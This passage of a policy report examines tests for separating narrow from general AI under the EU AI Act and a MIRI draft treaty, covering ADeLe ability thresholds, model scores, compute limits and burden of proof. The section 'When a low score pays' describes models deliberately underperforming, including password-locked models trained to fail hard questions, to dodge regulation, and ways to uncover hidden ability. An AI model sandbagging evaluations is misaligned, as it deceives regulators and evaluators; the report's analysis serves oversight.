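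2. Exclude models that cannot take instructions for flexible tasks. The instructions can be text, speech or a few worked examples.
3. Test the remaining models in four cognitive domains.
4. In each domain, plot the model's success rate against the difficulty of the questions and find the level at which it succeeds half the time. That level is its ability.
5. Combine the four abilities and compare the result with a threshold.

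The four domains come from a list of 14 abilities relevant to AI. The first is attention and search, which covers finding the relevant items in a stream of information. The others are understanding and expressing ideas, learning concepts from examples or instructions, and reasoning with logic and quantities. Burden and colleagues leave out abilities such as navigation and physical movement because much demanding mental work does not need them. They accept that someone else could defend a different selection.

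For the third and fourth steps, they recommend ADeLe, the set of annotated questions and difficulty scales described earlier. They prefer it to average benchmark scores because benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how often a guess succeeds. For the fifth step, they consider averaging the abilities or counting how many domains reach the threshold, for example three of the four. They do not recommend a particular threshold and think the authorities should choose it.

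They tried the procedure on 15 models. The table gives the results for eight of them, using three kinds of mean.

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.40 |
| DeepSeek distilled model, 14 billion parameters | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.09 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 |
| LLaMA-3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 |
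| LLaMA-3.2, 3 billion parameters | 2.35 | 2.33 | 2.32 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2.30 | 2.28 | 2.26 |
| Davinci-002 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

The threshold matters much more than the type of mean. With any of the three means, eight of the 15 models pass at 3.0 or 3.5, four pass at 4.0, and only o1 passes at 4.5. Burden and colleagues therefore suggest that the arithmetic mean, the simplest of the three, may be good enough.

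### Where to put the threshold

Burden and colleagues say that a threshold of 4.0 fits regulators' expectations and matches people's intuitions about which models are truly general, and they give GPT-4o as an example of a model that passes. But in their own table GPT-4o scores at most 3.90, so it fails under every mean. The error is small, but their case for 4.0 rests on its agreement with intuition, and they chose GPT-4o to illustrate that agreement. A threshold of 3.8 would include GPT-4o and exclude the largest LLaMA model, but most users would not call one general and the other narrow.

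A threshold of 4.0 is also high by human standards. About one person in 1,000 can answer a level 4 question by ADeLe's original rule of thumb, and one in 10,000 by Burden and colleagues' version. By either estimate, an ordinary adult who can cook, drive, write letters and learn a new job would fall well short. The work on human results described earlier showed that the scales are not accurate enough to take these figures literally, but the figures suggest that a threshold of 4.0 measures excellence more than range. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, fails even at 3.0, though people used it for many kinds of tasks.

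Burden and colleagues propose to calibrate the scales by testing people on a few hundred questions per domain. A threshold could then refer directly to human performance, such as the level that half of a chosen population reaches. Samples of ordinary size would be enough for the easier questions. Confirming that only one person in 100,000 can solve a problem would require testing about 100,000 people, so the researchers would estimate the top of the scale from the results lower down. They would also have to choose the population, since graduates and the general public would perform differently. A law about *competent* performance would depend mostly on the lower part of the scale, which is the easiest to measure.

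### Specialised systems and small chatbots

The study tested the scheme on 15 models, all of them language models. It therefore showed how the scheme ranks chatbots, but not whether the scheme excludes specialised systems, as a line between narrow and general models must.

The second step would remove most of those systems before the ability tests. A chess engine, a protein-structure predictor and a simple transcription model, for example, cannot take instructions for new tasks. This step is quick and probably right in most cases, but it includes no test for whether a system can take instructions. Evo 2, the DNA model from the previous section, could infer some abstract rules from worked examples written in DNA letters. Worked examples count as instructions, so Evo 2 arguably passes this step. The tester would then need comprehension and logic questions written in DNA letters, and nobody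 has such a set.

Image generators raise a similar difficulty. They do take instructions, and the Commission's indicator includes them. Burden and colleagues want testers to use each model's own type of output. But ADeLe contains only text, and it is unclear how a picture would show level 4 quantitative reasoning.

The finding that the type of mean hardly matters may not hold for specialised models, because it comes from models whose four abilities were fairly even. Suppose a developer trains a language model mainly for mathematics, and it scores 5.0 in reasoning, 4.5 in learning concepts, 4.0 in attention and 2.5 in comprehension and expression. Its arithmetic mean is 4.0, its geometric mean 3.9 and its harmonic mean 3.7. With a threshold of 4.0, the model is general by the arithmetic mean and narrow by the other two. It is also general if three passes out of four are enough. Before choosing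 a rule, an authority should try each one on dozens of specialised models that accept instructions, because those are the cases where the rules give different results.

Small chatbots cause the opposite problem, since they can be general by size and training but fail on ability. LLaMA-3.2 with 3 billion parameters is three times as large as the model in the Act's recital, and a model of that size passes 10²³ operations after about 5.6 trillion tokens. Yet LLaMA-3.2 scores 2.35, below every threshold from 3 to 4. That score shows that the model is weak, not that it is narrow. The Act requires competence as well as range, so excluding such a model may be legally correct. Calling it narrow would still be misleading, and a treaty that gave special permission to "narrow" systems should not give it to every weak chatbot.

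### Narrow AI in proposals to ban superintelligence

The MIRI draft treaty introduced at the start of the report relies on computing limits (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and further training of existing models above 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need a report in advance and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. (The commentary on the draft describes this range as needing only a report, which conflicts with the article itself.) Smaller runs would need neither.

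These limits apply whatever the model is for, so a weather model and a chatbot with the same amount of training are treated the same unless the treaty's technical body grants an exemption. The draft mentions self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations as candidates. An exempt project could go above 10²⁴ operations under supervision, or expect approval in the middle range. The head of the technical body would decide which other activities are safe, and the United States or China could veto the decision. A separate article permits research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, if it does not advance "general cognitive capabilities".

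The draft defines AI and superintelligence but not narrow AI, and it has no capability test for exemptions. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit training by what the resulting system can do. They chose to limit computing instead because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. Capability matters only once training is under way, when the technical body can pause a run that shows worrying abilities. The draft also provides for evaluating models from the middle range, which would help the body adjust the limits.

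The exemptions still need a standard, or their size would depend on who ran the technical body. A company that wants to train a protein model with 2 × 10²⁴ operations would have to convince the body that the model will be narrow. Before training, its best evidence would be the restricted training data. Afterwards, the body could test the model outside its field and measure how much it improves with a fixed amount of fine-tuning.

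Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, an essay published by the Future of Life Institute, argues for preventing the development of AGI and superintelligence. Its chapter *What are AGI and superintelligence?* defines narrow AI as AI trained for a specific task or family of tasks. Such AI excels at those tasks but lacks general intelligence and cannot transfer what it has learned. The chapter defines general-purpose AI as AI that can adapt to various tasks, including some it was not trained for. These definitions are based at least partly on capability, but the chapter gives no test or pass mark, and Aguirre describes his categories as points on continuous scales.

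One of Aguirre's examples shows why a legal test would need more detail. He lists DeepMind's MuZero as general-purpose and chess programs as narrow. MuZero is a training method, which can be more general than the networks it produces, so lawmakers would have to specify which of the two a law covers. Aguirre also has a category of "tool AI", which combines general-purpose AI of roughly human ability with narrow AI and guaranteed control. Some of the systems he wants people to build are therefore general, and he cares about control as well as how general a system is.

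The table applies the European rule and the MIRI draft to the report's five test cases. The amounts of training are invented.

| System | Training operations | European guidelines | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | 2 × 10²⁴ | not general | banned without an exemption |
| Speech transcription model | 2 × 10²⁴ | indicator met, but not general if it only transcribes | banned without an exemption |
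| Protein-structure predictor | 5 × 10²² | not general | report and approval |
| Small chatbot | 2 × 10²³ | presumed general, unless tests show otherwise | report and approval |
| Frontier language model | 10²⁶ | general | banned |

The two rules differ most in how they treat large specialised systems. In Europe, such a system is exempt from the duties for general-purpose models if it is proven to be narrow. Under the draft treaty, the same proof would only support a request for permission.

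### When a low score pays

Developers usually want high scores, but once a law regulates narrow systems more lightly, some will want low ones, which are much easier to produce. A developer could use poor prompts, withhold tools or choose a harness that discards the model's reasoning. It could also train the model to fail, as researchers did with the password-locked models.

A modest amount of deliberate failure can be enough. Suppose a model's true ability is 4.3 and its success rate follows the S-shaped curve used earlier, with a slope of 1 and the ability level as the midpoint. If it deliberately fails 15% of all questions at random, its success rate at level *l* becomes:

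0.85 / (1 + e^(l − 4.3))

This equals one half at a level of about 3.94, so the model now falls below a threshold of 4.0. An inspector might notice, because the model would also fail about 18% of the level 1 questions, which should be trivial for it. But if a developer trained the model to fail only the questions above level 3.9, its results on easy questions would look normal.

Burden and colleagues acknowledge that developers might exploit small changes near the threshold. They recommend testing in a controlled environment with restricted access, settings fixed in advance, and small variations such as paraphrased questions. They also recommend updating the questions regularly, since leaked ones inflate scores. Controlled access prevents a developer from choosing a bad prompt, but a model that has learned to fail can still score low. To uncover its hidden ability, testers need permission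 to fine-tune it. Fine-tuning recovered most of the hidden ability in many of the password experiments.

A developer can also divide a product so that every part is narrow. The switchboard company described earlier, with its thousand specialist programs, would sell a very broad product without owning a general model. The European definition applies to models, so regulators who tested each program would find nothing to regulate. This is a smaller problem for a treaty against superintelligence than for consumer protection, because the switchboard cannot learn a task that none of its programs covers.

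### Who has to prove what

When a test result is close to the threshold, the burden of proof decides the outcome. Suppose the threshold is 4.0 and a model scores 3.9 with a standard error of 0.1, so its true ability is probably between 3.7 and 4.1. A regulator who has to prove that the model is general will fail, and the model will go unregulated. A developer who has to prove that it is not general will also fail, and the model will be regulated.

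The EU's most detailed rules about proof apply to a higher category, general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The company can dispute this, but it has to supply the evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results. According to the European Commission, the company's arguments must manifestly call the presumption into question. The company's duties continue while the Commission decides. Promises of safeguards do not help its case, because safeguards reduce the risk from a capability but do not show that the model lacks it.

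The Commission can also place a model in this category on its own initiative. The criteria in the EU AI Act's *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the amount of computing used, and the types of input and output. *Recital 111* says that thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors of generality". Tests that decide whether a model is general at all should arguably meet at least the same standard.

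A similar presumption would suit the lower line. The developer knows the training data, has the best tools for testing the model and gains from the exemption, so it is fair to ask it for evidence of narrowness. The law can meet the usual objection, that nobody can prove a negative, by specifying what evidence is enough: a random sample of task families, a stated effort at elicitation and a maximum share of passes. As calculated earlier, if the elicitation works, failure in all of 60 independent families limits the plausible share of families the model can pass to about 5%.

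The draft treaty goes further by presuming that anyone who exceeds its computing limits without permission is trying to create superintelligence. The difference reflects how much harm each side thinks a mistake would do. If the EU wrongly exempts a small general-purpose model, its developer skips some documentation. Scher and colleagues believe that wrongly permitting one training run could lead to human extinction. Anyone who agrees should accept refusing many harmless runs to prevent a catastrophic one, but the rule will seem far too strict to people who doubt the danger.

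### Safety margins and retesting

A safety margin lowers the score at which a model stops counting as narrow. It has to cover both chance variation and ability that the test failed to bring out, which is often the larger of the two. As described earlier, two changes to the harness nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games, an increase that no calculation of sampling error would have predicted.

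Suppose independent testers find that better prompts, tools and light fine-tuning raise the ability of similar models by up to 0.4, and sampling error accounts for another 0.2. With a threshold of 4.0, a developer could claim the exemption only if its model scored below 3.4. In Burden and colleagues' sample, this would increase the number of models treated as general from four to eight, adding GPT-4o, the DeepSeek distilled model with 7 billion parameters and the two largest LLaMA models. Here the margin mostly corrects a threshold that was too high. If the threshold were already low, the same margin would lead to more weak models being treated as general even though their developers had not hidden any ability.

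Models also change after the test. The Commission treats everything a company does to its general-purpose model after the main training run, including later training and releases, as part of the same model's lifecycle. A company that has won an exemption from the systemic-risk category must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially. An exemption for narrow systems could work the same way, with a retest required after further training or the addition of new tools or types of input. A better elicitation method should also trigger a retest, because it can show that the original result was wrong even though the model has not changed.

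Retesting is of little use once a developer has published a model's parameters, because anyone can keep a copy and an authority that later finds the model to be general cannot recall it. A sensible rule would require a larger margin below the legal line before such a release, based on what outsiders could achieve by fine-tuning the model on a realistic budget.

Burden and colleagues also recommend revising the threshold itself as new models appear. This is right for the EU's systemic-risk category, which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models, but it is harder to justify for generality. A model that could competently do a wide range of tasks in 2025 can still do them in 2026, so it does not become narrow when other models improve. The authority should revise the test questions when they leak and the scales when better human data become available, but it should not raise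 the threshold just because the best models have improved.

### The case for simpler proxies

A count of training operations looks attractive by comparison. Even a small company can estimate it before training begins, without running any tests, and a model cannot lower it by underperforming on tests. Inspectors can check it, at least roughly, from the number of chips and how long they ran. Scher and colleagues compare their limits to the 150-kiloton cap on underground nuclear tests that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to in 1974, and note that numerical limits prevent disputes over the meaning of words.

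A fixed computing threshold becomes less accurate over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continues, a model that needed 10²³ operations in mid-2025 will need about 1.1 × 10²² in mid-2027, close to the threshold that the Commission considered too low. An authority can lower the limit to match, but it then catches more weather models and chess programs only because they used a lot of computing.

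The EU uses computing and output type as an indicator of which models are worth examining, and capability to decide disputed cases. This combination is better than either alone. It works well for a large transcription model, because the developer wants the exemption and so has a reason to produce the evidence. But the developer of a general model below the threshold gains nothing by reporting it, and the Commission may never hear of it. Testing a random sample of models below the threshold would help find such models and show how often the indicator is wrong.

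The Commission's concern about burdening small companies now applies less to language models, because ADeLe's questions and ratings already exist and running a model through the questions once measures all the abilities. An authority could run the test itself on any text model it was unsure about. It has no comparable test for models that work with sound, images, proteins or DNA, so it still has to judge those by the amount of computing, the type of output and what the developer discloses about the training data.
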